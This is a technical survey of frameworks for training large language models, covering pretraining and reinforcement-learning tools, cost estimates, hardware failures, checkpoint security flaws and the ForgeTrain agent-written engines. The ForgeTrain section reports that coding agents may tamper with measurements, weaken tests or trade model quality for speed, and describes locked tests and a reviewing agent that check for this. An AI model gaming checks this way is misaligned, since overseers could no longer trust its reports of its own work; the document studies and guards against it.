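These were once parts of a single package, NeMo 2.0. NVIDIA split it up because users had trouble finding what they needed and the training loop was hard to customise. The original repository now covers only speech models.

NVIDIA used these tools together to train Nemotron 3 Super, its open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NeMo RL controlled the reinforcement learning. It sent tasks through NeMo Gym to vLLM, a separate open program for running models quickly, which generated the answers. Megatron Core then used the scored answers to update the weights.

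Megatron Core has a BSD licence and the NeMo code has an Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences are permissive, so a company can change the code and sell products made with it without publishing its changes. NVIDIA also provides containers, which make installation much easier by packaging a framework with matching versions of everything it needs. However, the *NeMo RL* container comes under NVIDIA's own software licence, so a firm that wants only the open terms has to build its own container from the source code.

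Containers also lag behind the newest code. The 26.06 container, listed in NVIDIA's *Software Component Versions*, has Megatron Core 0.18.0 and Megatron Bridge 0.5.0.

### The alternatives for pretraining

Microsoft's DeepSpeed was the first framework to include ZeRO. A user can wrap an existing PyTorch model in it and choose the sharding stage in a settings file. It can also move optimizer state to a server's ordinary memory when GPU memory runs short. Large projects have often combined it with Megatron's tensor parallelism, as NVIDIA and Microsoft did for their 530-billion-parameter model and the BigScience research collaboration did for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open-weight model released in 2022.

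PyTorch has its own version of fully sharded data parallelism, FSDP. TorchTitan, the PyTorch team's pretraining code, combines FSDP with tensor, pipeline and context parallelism. It is much shorter than Megatron and closer to ordinary PyTorch, so researchers can change it more easily.

The PyTorch route is slower for very large models. NeMo RL could at first train only with FSDP2, the current version of FSDP. NVIDIA then added Megatron Core because recomputing activations made each step too slow for models approaching hundreds of billions of parameters. The FSDP2 route also lacked some of NVIDIA's fastest GPU routines. NVIDIA was comparing two parts of its own product, and PyTorch's parallelism has improved since, but NVIDIA still advises using Megatron Core for very large models.

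JAX is Google's alternative to PyTorch. In MaxText, Google's open training code for JAX, the programmer marks how to divide each array and a compiler works out the communication between processors. MaxText runs on Google's TPU processors and on NVIDIA GPUs. A team that knows only PyTorch has to learn a different style of programming first.

Other chip makers have adapted Megatron to their own hardware. AMD's open framework Primus can run Megatron-LM on AMD GPUs, and Huawei's MindSpeed does the same for its Ascend processors. Users of adapted versions may wait a long time for new features, since *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested MindSpeed with Megatron Core 0.12.1, which NVIDIA released in May 2025.

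### Frameworks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs software that generates answers quickly and software that trains the model on them. The framework passes answers and scores to the trainer, then sends the updated weights back to the software that generates answers. Besides NeMo RL, the two most prominent open frameworks are verl and slime. verl comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. slime comes from the Tsinghua University group THUDM and is used by the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

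verl gives its users a wide choice. According to ByteDance's *verl 0.8.0* (2026), they can train with FSDP or Megatron, generate with vLLM or a similar program called SGLang, and run on NVIDIA or AMD GPUs. The project's pages also link to dozens of published methods and models that others have built with it.

slime is narrower on purpose. It joins Megatron to SGLang, and THUDM's *slime Documentation* explains that it passes Megatron's own settings straight through, so a user who knows Megatron has little new to learn. Its maintainers turn down features that they can't test routinely, and slime's contribution guide rules out keeping a modified copy of Megatron. A separate project, *slime-ascend*, adapts it to Huawei processors.

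Any framework of this kind has to deal with a mismatch between the generating program and the trainer. They hold the same weights but do the arithmetic differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities, and these differences can make training unstable. The team behind GLM-5, Z.ai's open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, ignored any token for which one probability was more than twice the other, according to the model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026).

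### Which models used which framework

A framework's list of supported models is poor evidence of which developers used it. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and many others for Megatron Bridge, but this means only that users can convert or train models with those architectures. Technical reports are more reliable, although developers of closed models seldom disclose which framework they used.

According to its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek trained V3 with HAI-LLM, a lightweight framework that its engineers wrote from scratch, rather than with Megatron or DeepSpeed. The run used 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, with 16 pipeline stages, experts spread over 64 GPUs and no tensor parallelism. In February 2025 DeepSeek published some of the underlying tools, including its pipeline schedule and its software for exchanging tokens between experts, but not HAI-LLM itself. Outsiders can still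 train a model of the same design, because NVIDIA has since added support for it to Megatron Core.

Z.ai used slime for reinforcement learning across the whole GLM-5 series. The GLM-5 report describes slime as the company's unified post-training system, and slime's project page lists GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 among the models trained with it. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, also names it as the team's framework. It is safe to infer from slime's design that Z.ai used the Megatron backend, though the report's description of slime doesn't mention Megatron. The pretraining framework is unknown because Z.ai describes its memory-saving methods, several of which Megatron also offers, but doesn't name the software.

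AMD used NVIDIA's Megatron-LM to train Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on its own MI300X and MI325X GPUs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists Primus, running Megatron-LM, as the framework for pretraining and the first stages of post-training. For reinforcement learning, the team used Miles, an open framework developed from slime, with Megatron as the trainer.

The choice of pretraining framework caused extra work later for Motif 3, a model from the South Korean company Motif Technologies. The team had pretrained it with an in-house version of TorchTitan but wanted to use NeMo RL for reinforcement learning. NeMo RL would have required a second implementation of the model, which might have behaved slightly differently from the first. *Motif 3* (2026) explains that the team instead wrote an add-on that lets NeMo RL train with TorchTitan, without changing NeMo RL's own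 code.

ByteDance used verl for its reasoning model Seed-Thinking-v1.5 and for a preview version of Doubao-1.5-pro. verl's pages also list Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Microsoft Research and Amazon, but the list mixes users with contributors and does not link them to particular models.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Largest scale shown | Hardware | Ease of change | Parallelism | Known users |
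|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, with Megatron Bridge | 6,144 H100s (speed test) | NVIDIA; AMD through Primus | Hard: large codebase with many settings | Data, sharded, tensor, pipeline, context, expert | Nemotron 3 Super, Instella-MoE |
| DeepSpeed | 4,480 A100s, with Megatron | NVIDIA, AMD and others | Easy to add to an existing model | Sharded data, pipeline; tensor often through Megatron | Megatron-Turing NLG, BLOOM |
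| FSDP and TorchTitan | 512 H100s in the developers' 2024 tests | Whatever PyTorch supports | Easy: short, ordinary PyTorch | Sharded data, tensor, pipeline, context, expert | OLMo (FSDP), Motif 3 (TorchTitan) |
| MaxText | Over 50,000 TPUs (speed test) | Google TPUs, NVIDIA | Fairly easy for those who know JAX | Sharded data, tensor, pipeline, context, expert | Google |
| MindSpeed | 32 processors in He and colleagues' comparison | Huawei Ascend | Similar to Megatron | Mostly Megatron's | MiniCPM5 1B comparison run |
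| NeMo RL | 120-billion-parameter model | NVIDIA | Moderate; two trainers to choose from | That of PyTorch or Megatron | Nemotron 3 Super, Motif 3 |
| verl | Trillion-parameter model, training only small added matrices | NVIDIA, AMD | Easy for new learning methods | That of FSDP or Megatron | Seed-Thinking-v1.5 |
| slime | 744-billion-parameter model | NVIDIA; Ascend through a separate version | Easy: small codebase | Megatron's | GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2 |

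The scales come from different kinds of tests, so they show what people have managed with each framework and not where its limits lie.

### A university with 8 GPUs

A group this small should start with AutoModel or TorchTitan. NVIDIA recommends AutoModel for training on up to about 1,000 GPUs because it doesn't require converting checkpoints.

Memory limits the size of the model the group can train. Its eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, fully sharded training of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 GB, or 16 GB on each GPU, which leaves plenty of room for activations. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.12 TB, which doesn't fit. The group could still adapt one with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, because the frozen weights take only 140 GB in 16-bit precision.

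Pretraining is possible on a small scale. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Eight GPUs that each sustain 400 teraFLOPS would finish in about ten hours. A model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens would need 64 times as much computation and take about four weeks. On the small model, a 10 per cent faster framework would save the group only about an hour, so it is more important that its students can read and change the code.

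### A national laboratory with 4,000 GPUs

At this size, Megatron Core is the best starting point on NVIDIA hardware, preferably through Megatron Bridge, which makes it easy for the laboratory to publish its model in the Hugging Face format. When NVIDIA tested a model of GPT-3's size and went from 96 to 4,608 H100s with the same batch size, MFU fell only from 47 to 42 per cent, so 48 times as many GPUs ran about 43 times as fast. NVIDIA tested only speed and did not train the model to completion.

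Small differences in efficiency matter, since a 5 per cent gain is equivalent to adding 200 GPUs. The laboratory should spend a few days timing its own model on its machines with two candidate frameworks. It should then keep the same version for the whole run, because new releases come out every two months and upgrading during a two-month run is risky. On other hardware, the natural candidates are Primus for AMD, MindSpeed for Ascend and MaxText for TPUs.

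### A company that only does post-training

A company that adapts open-weight models does not need a pretraining framework. If it only fine-tunes on examples of good answers, AutoModel is enough. For reinforcement learning, it should use the FSDP trainer for models with up to tens of billions of parameters and the Megatron trainer for models with hundreds of billions.

The choice among the three frameworks depends largely on the team. verl suits a team that wants to try several methods or uses AMD hardware. slime suits a team that already knows Megatron and wants a small codebase. NeMo RL suits a team that wants NVIDIA's tested recipes and the tasks in NeMo Gym. A single GPU is enough to try NeMo RL, since NVIDIA provides an example with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

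Open frameworks can also train very large models. In December 2025 the company Mind Lab reported using verl and Megatron Bridge to train a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 64 H800 GPUs. The company used LoRA, which avoids storing gradients and optimizer state for the original weights.

### ForgeTrain: engines written by coding agents

He and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, question whether teams should keep using general frameworks at all. Megatron has to work for every model and machine that its users have, and in their view this imposes a "generality tax" on each user. Design choices that have to suit everyone are rarely the best for one particular job, and the layers of code that handle all the options take time at every step.

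Megatron Core 0.15 reportedly has 128,275 lines of code, and about one line in 134 checks a setting to determine what runs next. The program goes through seven layers of Python code to start one common matrix multiplication in the attention block.

Their clearest example is the setting for the number of queues that feed work to a GPU. Megatron's method for overlapping tensor-parallel communication with computation needs a single queue so that operations start in the right order, while its method for expert parallelism needs several. A model that uses both kinds of parallelism can therefore have only one of the speed-ups, and Megatron prints a warning that the user must choose one. A program written for that one model could set the order of operations directly and have both.

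General frameworks made sense when code was expensive to write. He et al. argue that coding agents, AI models that write and run programs on their own, have made it cheap enough to build a new training engine for every combination of model and hardware. Their system, ForgeTrain, builds each engine from an empty repository with no human help once it starts.

#### How it builds an engine

The agent starts with a trusted reference framework, such as Megatron-LM, and a description of the model and hardware. It then works in three phases:

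1. It runs the reference and records the intermediate results, including activations, gradients and optimizer state. It also writes the tests for the later phases.
2. It writes an engine that reproduces these results bit for bit. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model MiniCPM4, 522 arrays of numbers had to match exactly. An engine that passed this phase on eight GPUs ran at about 80 per cent of Megatron's speed.
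3. It makes the engine faster. Results may now differ in the last digits, as they do whenever a program adds numbers in a different order, but the quality of training has to stay the same. The system keeps changes that pass a real training run and undoes the others.

The exact match in the second phase makes errors easier to find. Two frameworks can produce similar learning curves even when one has a bug, because errors can cancel out or stay small for thousands of steps. If the engine begins as an exact copy, any new problem must come from a later change.

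#### Checks against cheating

An agent with a speed target might tamper with the measurement or make the task easier. ForgeTrain therefore locks the tests, the workload and the reference results before the second phase, and lets the agent edit only its own engine. A second agent reviews the work for invented measurements, altered workloads, weakened tests and attempts to pass off another program's work as the engine's own.

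He and colleagues tested an agent without this system on a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. The agent sped up training by keeping optimizer state in 16 bits instead of 32, which may harm the model, so the team did not count the result as a gain. In another test, they kept the intermediate goals but removed the rule about training quality. That agent still treated an exact match as compulsory and was stuck near 37 per cent MFU after 33 rounds, while the full system reached 46.1 per cent.

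One remaining weakness is that an agent also writes the tests, before the system locks them. A mistake at that stage could affect everything that follows, and probably only a long training run would expose it.

#### Results

All seven engines beat their reference framework. The gains are relative, so going from 42.4 to 46.2 per cent MFU counts as a gain of about 9 per cent.

| Model | Processors | Reference | Reference MFU (%) | New engine MFU (%) | Gain (%) |
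|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2 H100 | Megatron-LM | 42.4 | 46.2 | 9.1 |
| MiniCPM4 0.5B | 2 H100 | Megatron-LM | 43.9 | 46.1 | 4.9 |
| MiniCPM5 1B | 2 H100 | Megatron-LM | 48.5 | 50.8 | 4.7 |
| MiniCPM5 16B, mixture of experts | 8 H100 | Megatron-LM | 23.5 | 27.6 | 17.7 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 8 H100 | Megatron-LM | 48.7 | 51.2 | 5.2 |
| MiniCPM5 1B | 2 Ascend 910 | MindSpeed | 40.2 | 46.4 | 15.5 |
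| MiniCPM5 130M | 2 Ascend 910 | PyTorch | 23.0 | 30.6 | 33.2 |

Dense models on NVIDIA hardware gained 5 to 9 per cent. Gains were larger where the reference was less efficient or where engineers had probably spent less time tuning it. Much of the extra speed came from merging operations. Megatron goes through all the weights three times at the end of each training step, to limit the size of the gradients, apply Adam and make the 16-bit copy. The new engine for MiniCPM4 0.5B does all three in one pass.

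#### Which engines had long runs

Only three engines went through long training runs, and they were slower versions than those in the table:

- **MiniCPM4 0.5B**, on 16 H100s, reached 41.66 per cent MFU against Megatron's 40.3, a gain of 3.4 per cent. It trained only the last phase of pretraining, from a checkpoint that both frameworks shared. After identical fine-tuning, the model averaged 53.84 on six benchmarks, against 53.16 for the one trained with Megatron.
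- **MiniCPM5 1B**, on 32 Ascend processors, reached 37.0 per cent against MindSpeed's 33.6, a gain of 10 per cent. It also trained only the last phase, of 48,000 steps. The final losses, which measure prediction error, differed by just 0.0001, and the benchmark averages were 38.22 and 38.90.
- **MiniCPM5 130M**, on two Ascend processors, reached 24.9 per cent against PyTorch's 23.0, a gain of 8 per cent. This was the only engine that trained a model from start to finish. Its average was 23.88, against 22.95.

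The averages are close, and the new engines did better in two of the three comparisons. Individual benchmarks varied more. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 4.7 points lower than its counterpart on a reasoning test and 3.5 points higher on a programming test. There was only one run of each kind, so chance could explain differences of this size. The evidence is therefore fairly good that the engines train these three small models correctly. No long run supports the 33.2 per cent gain or the 17.7 per cent gain on the mixture-of-experts model.

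He and colleagues also measured against Megatron Core 0.15, from December 2025, and NVIDIA had reached version 0.19 by August 2026. In June NVIDIA reported training DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 teraFLOPS per GPU on GB300s, a third faster than the 1,233 that Yan and colleagues had measured with version 0.16. Different settings may explain part of the increase, but it is larger than the gain any of the seven engines made over its reference. He and colleagues also could not confirm that MindSpeed counts operations the same way they do, which leaves some doubt about the Ascend gain for the 1-billion-parameter model.

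They acknowledge that they have not shown the method on larger models or maintained an engine over time. None of the engines used pipeline parallelism, and the largest run had 32 processors, so the hardest problems of a 4,000-GPU job did not arise. For a laboratory running jobs of that size, the method is worth trying alongside Megatron but is not yet a replacement for it.

An engine written by an agent may be worthwhile sooner for a company that trains the same small model many times. The MiniCPM4 0.5B engine became faster than Megatron after the agent had worked on it for about ten hours, and it reached its final speed two to three days later. The agent still needed an existing framework to copy from and check each engine against, and the engines for NVIDIA hardware also called NVIDIA's libraries. This dependence affects whether restricting such code could work.

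## Running a large job and checking the result

A team can estimate the cost of a training run before it starts. At about six operations per parameter for each token, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly

C = 6ND

In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the activations. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters active for each token, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* explains. The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, with passages of 4,096 tokens, these add at most 8 per cent.

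Training that model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The training time depends on the model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the processors' peak speed that goes into the model's own computation. An H100 peaks at about 989 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40 per cent MFU it does about 396 trillion useful operations a second. The table assumes $2 per GPU-hour.

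| MFU | GPU-hours | Days on 4,096 H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9 million | 60 | $11.8 million |
| 40% | 4.4 million | 45 | $8.8 million |
| 50% | 3.5 million | 36 | $7.1 million |

Going from 40 to 50 per cent would save about 0.9 million GPU-hours. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *LM-SimBench* that DeepSeek used the same price to estimate the cost of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. These figures cover only the final run, not staff, experiments or failed attempts.

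In NVIDIA's tests on H100s, MFU rose from 41 per cent for the smallest model to 47 or 48 per cent for the largest, because GPUs handle large matrices more efficiently. NVIDIA timed everything in each step, including loading data and writing logs, but short speed tests don't capture the breakdowns that happen over weeks of training. Meta's Llama 3 70B is almost the same size as the example, and Meta trained it on just over 15 trillion tokens. Its April 2024 model card lists 6.4 million H100-hours, which works out at an average of only 28 per cent MFU. Meta does not explain the difference in the card, though restarts and slower stretches probably account for some of it. A sensible budget would treat 4.4 million GPU-hours as the low end.

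### Small trials and scaling tests

The first trial can run on one server with a small model of the same design. A model with random weights should assign every token about the same probability. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct token, should therefore start near the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For the 131,072-token vocabulary in NVIDIA's speed tests, that is 11.8. A much lower starting loss suggests that the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

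Next, the team trains the model repeatedly on a few passages. The loss should fall almost to zero as the model memorises them. The team also stops a job, resumes it from a checkpoint and compares it with a run that never stopped. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the checkpoint is missing something, such as the position in the data or the state of the random number generator.

A scaling test then shows whether the planned layout still works on thousands of GPUs. The earlier 512-GPU layout uses 32 GPUs and four pipeline stages for each copy of the model, so 4,096 GPUs would hold 128 copies. With a batch of 1,024 passages, each copy would get only 8 micro-batches, and the pipeline's idle time would be 3/8 of its working time. A batch of 4,096 passages would reduce that to 3/32, or 9.4 per cent. At 40 per cent MFU, each step with this larger batch would take about 4.3 seconds, so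 a test of a few minutes on the real machines is enough to check the estimate.

Simulators can reduce the number of layouts a team has to try. Dong and colleagues collected measurements from 348 layouts of 23 model settings on Huawei processors, and used some of them to test two simulators on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. One simulator, vTrain, predicted the time per step with an average error of 1.86 per cent and ranked all six test layouts correctly. It first needed measurements from ten other layouts on the same hardware, and it does not estimate memory use. Six layouts of one small model are weak evidence for a 4,096-GPU job, so a team should use a simulator to shortlist layouts and then time the best few itself.

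### Launching with a fixed software environment

Containers help a team keep the same software from the last test to the end of the run. *Sarus Suite* (Madonna, Chesi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre uses them. A user writes a short file that names the container image, the data folders and the settings, tests it interactively, and then submits the same file to the job scheduler. Megatron-LM ran as fast with this setup as with the centre's existing container software.

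Even with a container, the Swiss system takes GPU drivers and some communication libraries from the host machine when the job starts, so the team has to record those versions too, along with the code version, the random seeds and the order of the training data. Without these records, the team may be unable to repeat a faulty step later.

### Hardware failures

Large jobs fail often because every GPU depends on the others. If one stops, the rest wait for its part of an all-reduce until the operation times out.

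*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's pretraining job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about once every three hours. Meta traced about 78 per cent of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, most of them in the GPUs or their memory. Automation handled nearly all the stops, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. The job still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

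That is about 3.8 failures per thousand server-days, with eight GPUs in each server. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues at Meta found rates of 6.5 and 2.3 on two clusters of older A100 GPUs (*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, 2024). The 45-day job on 512 servers would fail about 87 times at the Llama 3 rate, and about 150 or 50 times at the two A100 rates.

Recovery methods have improved. ByteDance reported in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 per cent of its time on productive training. A recovery system detects the failure, replaces the suspect server with a spare and restarts the job from the latest checkpoint. It also has to find GPUs that have slowed down without failing, because one slow GPU holds back all the others.

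### How often to save a checkpoint

A training checkpoint for the example model takes about 840 GB, the size of its optimizer state, compared with 140 GB for the final 16-bit weights. Megatron Core can load a checkpoint and resume the job under a different parallel layout, which helps if a failure leaves fewer servers available.

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Suppose a save pauses training for a time c, failures occur every M on average, and the team saves at intervals of T. Saving takes up a fraction c/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs a further T/(2M). The total is smallest when

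T = √(2cM)

J. W. Young published this rule in 1974. With 87 failures in 45 days, M is about 12.4 hours. If each save pauses training for one minute, the best interval between saves is 39 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up 5.2 per cent of the run, or 2.3 days. Many frameworks can shorten the pause by copying the data to the server's ordinary memory and writing it to disk while training continues. With a five-second pause, the best interval is 11 minutes and the lost time falls to 1.5 per cent.

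Restarting takes time too. At 15 minutes each, 87 restarts would add almost a day.

The team should also keep some older checkpoints. An error can go unnoticed for days, and by then all the recent checkpoints may contain its effects.

### Errors that do not stop the job

**Loss spikes** are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Some fade within a few steps, but others do lasting damage. Google reported in a 2022 paper that it saw about 20 while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the spikes did not come back, so bad data alone could not have caused them. Newer methods may prevent the problem. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it had trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike,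 using an optimizer that keeps attention scores from growing too large.

To investigate a spike, a team can replay the same steps from the last good checkpoint on different servers. If the software gives identical results every time and the spike returns, the cause is probably the data, settings or code. If the spike disappears, the original hardware is the most likely cause.

**Silent data corruption** occurs when a processor returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. In its first Gemini report (2023), Google said it expected such faults to affect training every week or two at Gemini's scale. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected stops in Llama 3's training to them, but that counts only the cases it noticed. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on faulty servers that a cloud provider had taken out of service,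 and compared them with models trained on healthy servers. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and some runs had loss spikes.

A common check is to compare the weights of the data-parallel copies, which should be identical after every step. This check doesn't catch a wrong gradient computed by one GPU, because the all-reduce spreads the error to every copy and they still agree. The team therefore also needs to repeat a step on other GPUs from time to time and compare the results bit for bit, and to run calculations with known answers on each server between jobs.

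Changing the parallel layout can alter the results slightly even when nothing is wrong. Splitting a matrix over eight GPUs instead of four changes the order in which the partial sums are added, and the order matters because computers round after each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

It is hard to tell rounding differences from a real bug, such as dividing the gradients by the wrong number of copies. A team can load one checkpoint into both layouts, turn off random operations such as dropout, and compare the loss and gradients on the same batch. It can then repeat the test in higher precision. Differences from rounding should shrink greatly, while those from a bug will stay about the same. Matching a reference framework bit for bit, as ForgeTrain did, is a stricter test.

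**Faulty conversion** to another format can spoil a good model after training. Megatron stores a model in slices, and the converter must join them in the right order, rename them and write a new settings file. If it swaps two matrices, the model usually produces gibberish. A wrong setting for token positions is harder to spot because it may affect only long passages.

To check a converted model, the team should run the same short and long passages through it and the original, then compare the scores each model gives every possible next token. The differences should be no larger than rounding explains. Test scores are too coarse to replace this comparison. Converting the model back and comparing the weights is also useful, but it won't catch a mistake the converter makes in both directions. If the team publishes the weights, outsiders will usually receive only the converted version, so the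 team should test that version most thoroughly.

### How a checkpoint can carry an attack

A training framework can read the model's weights, the training data and often the passwords for other systems. It also loads files made by other people, which attackers can exploit. In June 2025, NVIDIA fixed two flaws in Megatron-LM that let attackers inject code through malicious files, according to AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory*. It has since fixed many more. A flaw from March 2026, listed in OSV's *CVE-2026-24152* (2026), let an attacker run code by persuading a user to load a malicious checkpoint.

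Loading a checkpoint from an untrusted source can run malicious code, because the traditional PyTorch format uses pickle, Python's general method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include function calls. In an ordinary checkpoint, a call might create an array. An attacker can instead insert a call that runs a command while the file is loading, before the user can inspect the weights. Security researchers call this the deserialization of untrusted data.

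In code injection, a script passes text from a file or a setting to the Python interpreter or the operating system's command line without checking it. Text that the programmer expected to be a file name or a number can then contain a command. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists four flaws of this kind from September 2025, including one in Megatron-LM's script for pretraining GPT models.

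NVIDIA rated most of these flaws as high severity. For example, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24151* (2026) gives a score of 7.8 out of 10 to a flaw in the part of Megatron-LM that runs a trained model. An attacker had to get a user to load a crafted input and could not exploit the flaw directly over a network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no exploitation, but it assessed the flaw only a day after publication. heise online's *Nvidia AI tools Megatron Bridge and NeMo Framework as entry point* also found no reports of attacks when NVIDIA fixed twelve flaws in February 2026. The lack of reported attacks is weak reassurance, since the owners of private training clusters have little reason to announce a break-in.

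Megatron Bridge needs particular care because its main purpose is to read checkpoints, which often come from strangers. NVIDIA fixed flaws in it in February, July (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24246*, 2026) and September.

| Date | Software | Flaws | Fixed in version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Megatron-LM | Two, through malicious files | 0.12.1 | AhnLab |
| September 2025 | Megatron-LM | Four code injections | 0.12.3 and 0.13.1 | AhnLab |
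| February 2026 | Megatron-LM | One, in loading checkpoints | 0.14.0 | MITRE |
| February 2026 | NeMo Framework | Ten | 2.6.1 | heise online |
| February 2026 | Megatron Bridge | Two, from poor checks on input | 0.2.2 | heise online |
| March 2026 | Megatron-LM | Several, including one in running models | 0.15.3 | MITRE |
| July 2026 | Megatron Bridge | One, in handling code | 0.4.1 | INCIBE |
| September 2026 | Megatron Bridge | Several, including untrusted data | 0.5.1 | OSV |

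Publishing the code helps both attackers and independent researchers look for flaws, and some of the researchers report what they find. In February 2026, one researcher, Tyler Zars, told NVIDIA about a flaw in NeMo's checkpoint loading. Zero Day Initiative's public advisory, *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), followed in July and reported a fix.

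### Protecting a training cluster

The simplest defence is a file format that cannot contain executable code. Hugging Face's safetensors format holds only the raw numbers and a short header with the name, shape and position of each array. It works well for finished weights, but training checkpoints often contain other objects too, which makes resuming someone else's training job riskier than downloading their model. Some models also come with their own Python code, and a safe weight format gives no protection if the user agrees to run that code.

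PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that accepts only a short list of approved object types, and version 2.6 made it the default in January 2025. This mode is worth having, but in versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run code even with it switched on.

Isolation limits the damage when other defences fail. A team can open and convert an unfamiliar checkpoint on a separate machine without internet access, passwords or access to other models, then copy only the safetensors file to the cluster. The program that loads the checkpoint should also run from an account with few permissions, because any malicious code gets the same permissions. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Megatron load_common Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that could let malicious code run as root, with full control of the machine.

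Pinning every package to an exact version keeps a bad or malicious update from entering a job unnoticed, but it also keeps old flaws in place. NVIDIA's 26.06 container lists Megatron Bridge 0.5.0, which has the flaws that version 0.5.1 fixed in September. A team that pinned that container in the summer needs to update Bridge separately or move to a newer container.

Patching is harder on shared machines because users often install their own copies. In its *Security Notice*, Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC) asked users to upgrade NeMo to version 2.4.0 by 8 October 2025. NVIDIA had announced that version's fixes in August, so some users may have run vulnerable software for more than a month.

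Upgrading software during a long training run can change the results. If a fix comes out mid-run, the team can take only that change, test it by replaying a few steps, and install it at the next restart. If the fix cannot wait for testing, the team should pause the job. Otherwise the job can continue in isolation, loading only its own checkpoints and data the team has already checked, and the team can upgrade fully before the next run.

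## What a team can do with the code but not the weights

Megatron Core can train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but a team that downloads it starts with random weights. To produce a capable model, the team also needs processors, text, a training recipe and people who can run a large job. Several public projects have reported how much of each they used.

### Four public projects

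BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022 on 384 A100s in a French public supercomputer. The run took three and a half months and about 1.1 million GPU-hours. BigScience published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and a diary of the run's problems. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained its own model, BloombergGPT, from scratch, with a design based on BLOOM's. Other models soon outperformed BLOOM, partly because it was trained on only 366 billion tokens, or about two per parameter. DeepMind had shown in 2022 that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes better use of computing power.

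Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how they modified Megatron-LM and trained the models on 15 trillion tokens. They published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, code, tests and the scripts for rebuilding the dataset. The telecoms company Swisscom offered Apertus to its business customers at launch.

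Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, and has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every intermediate checkpoint, the training logs, the code for each stage and the exact training text. They also released a larger pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which others can choose their own mixture. The Swiss team had already repeated part of the training of Ai2's earlier model, OLMo 2, to check that its own design was more efficient.

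NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family has three sizes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the smallest, with 31.6 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest, with 550 billion. The models are nearly fully open, because NVIDIA published the weights from before and after post-training, the recipes, the reinforcement-learning tasks and the data it had the right to redistribute.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Processors | Framework | Operations |
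|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 384 A100 | Megatron with DeepSpeed | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | Up to 4,096 GH200 | Modified Megatron-LM | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | Up to 1,024 H100 | Ai2's OLMo-core | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | GB200 | Megatron Core | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

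The Swiss team calculated the number of operations for Apertus, and the other figures follow from the 6ND rule.

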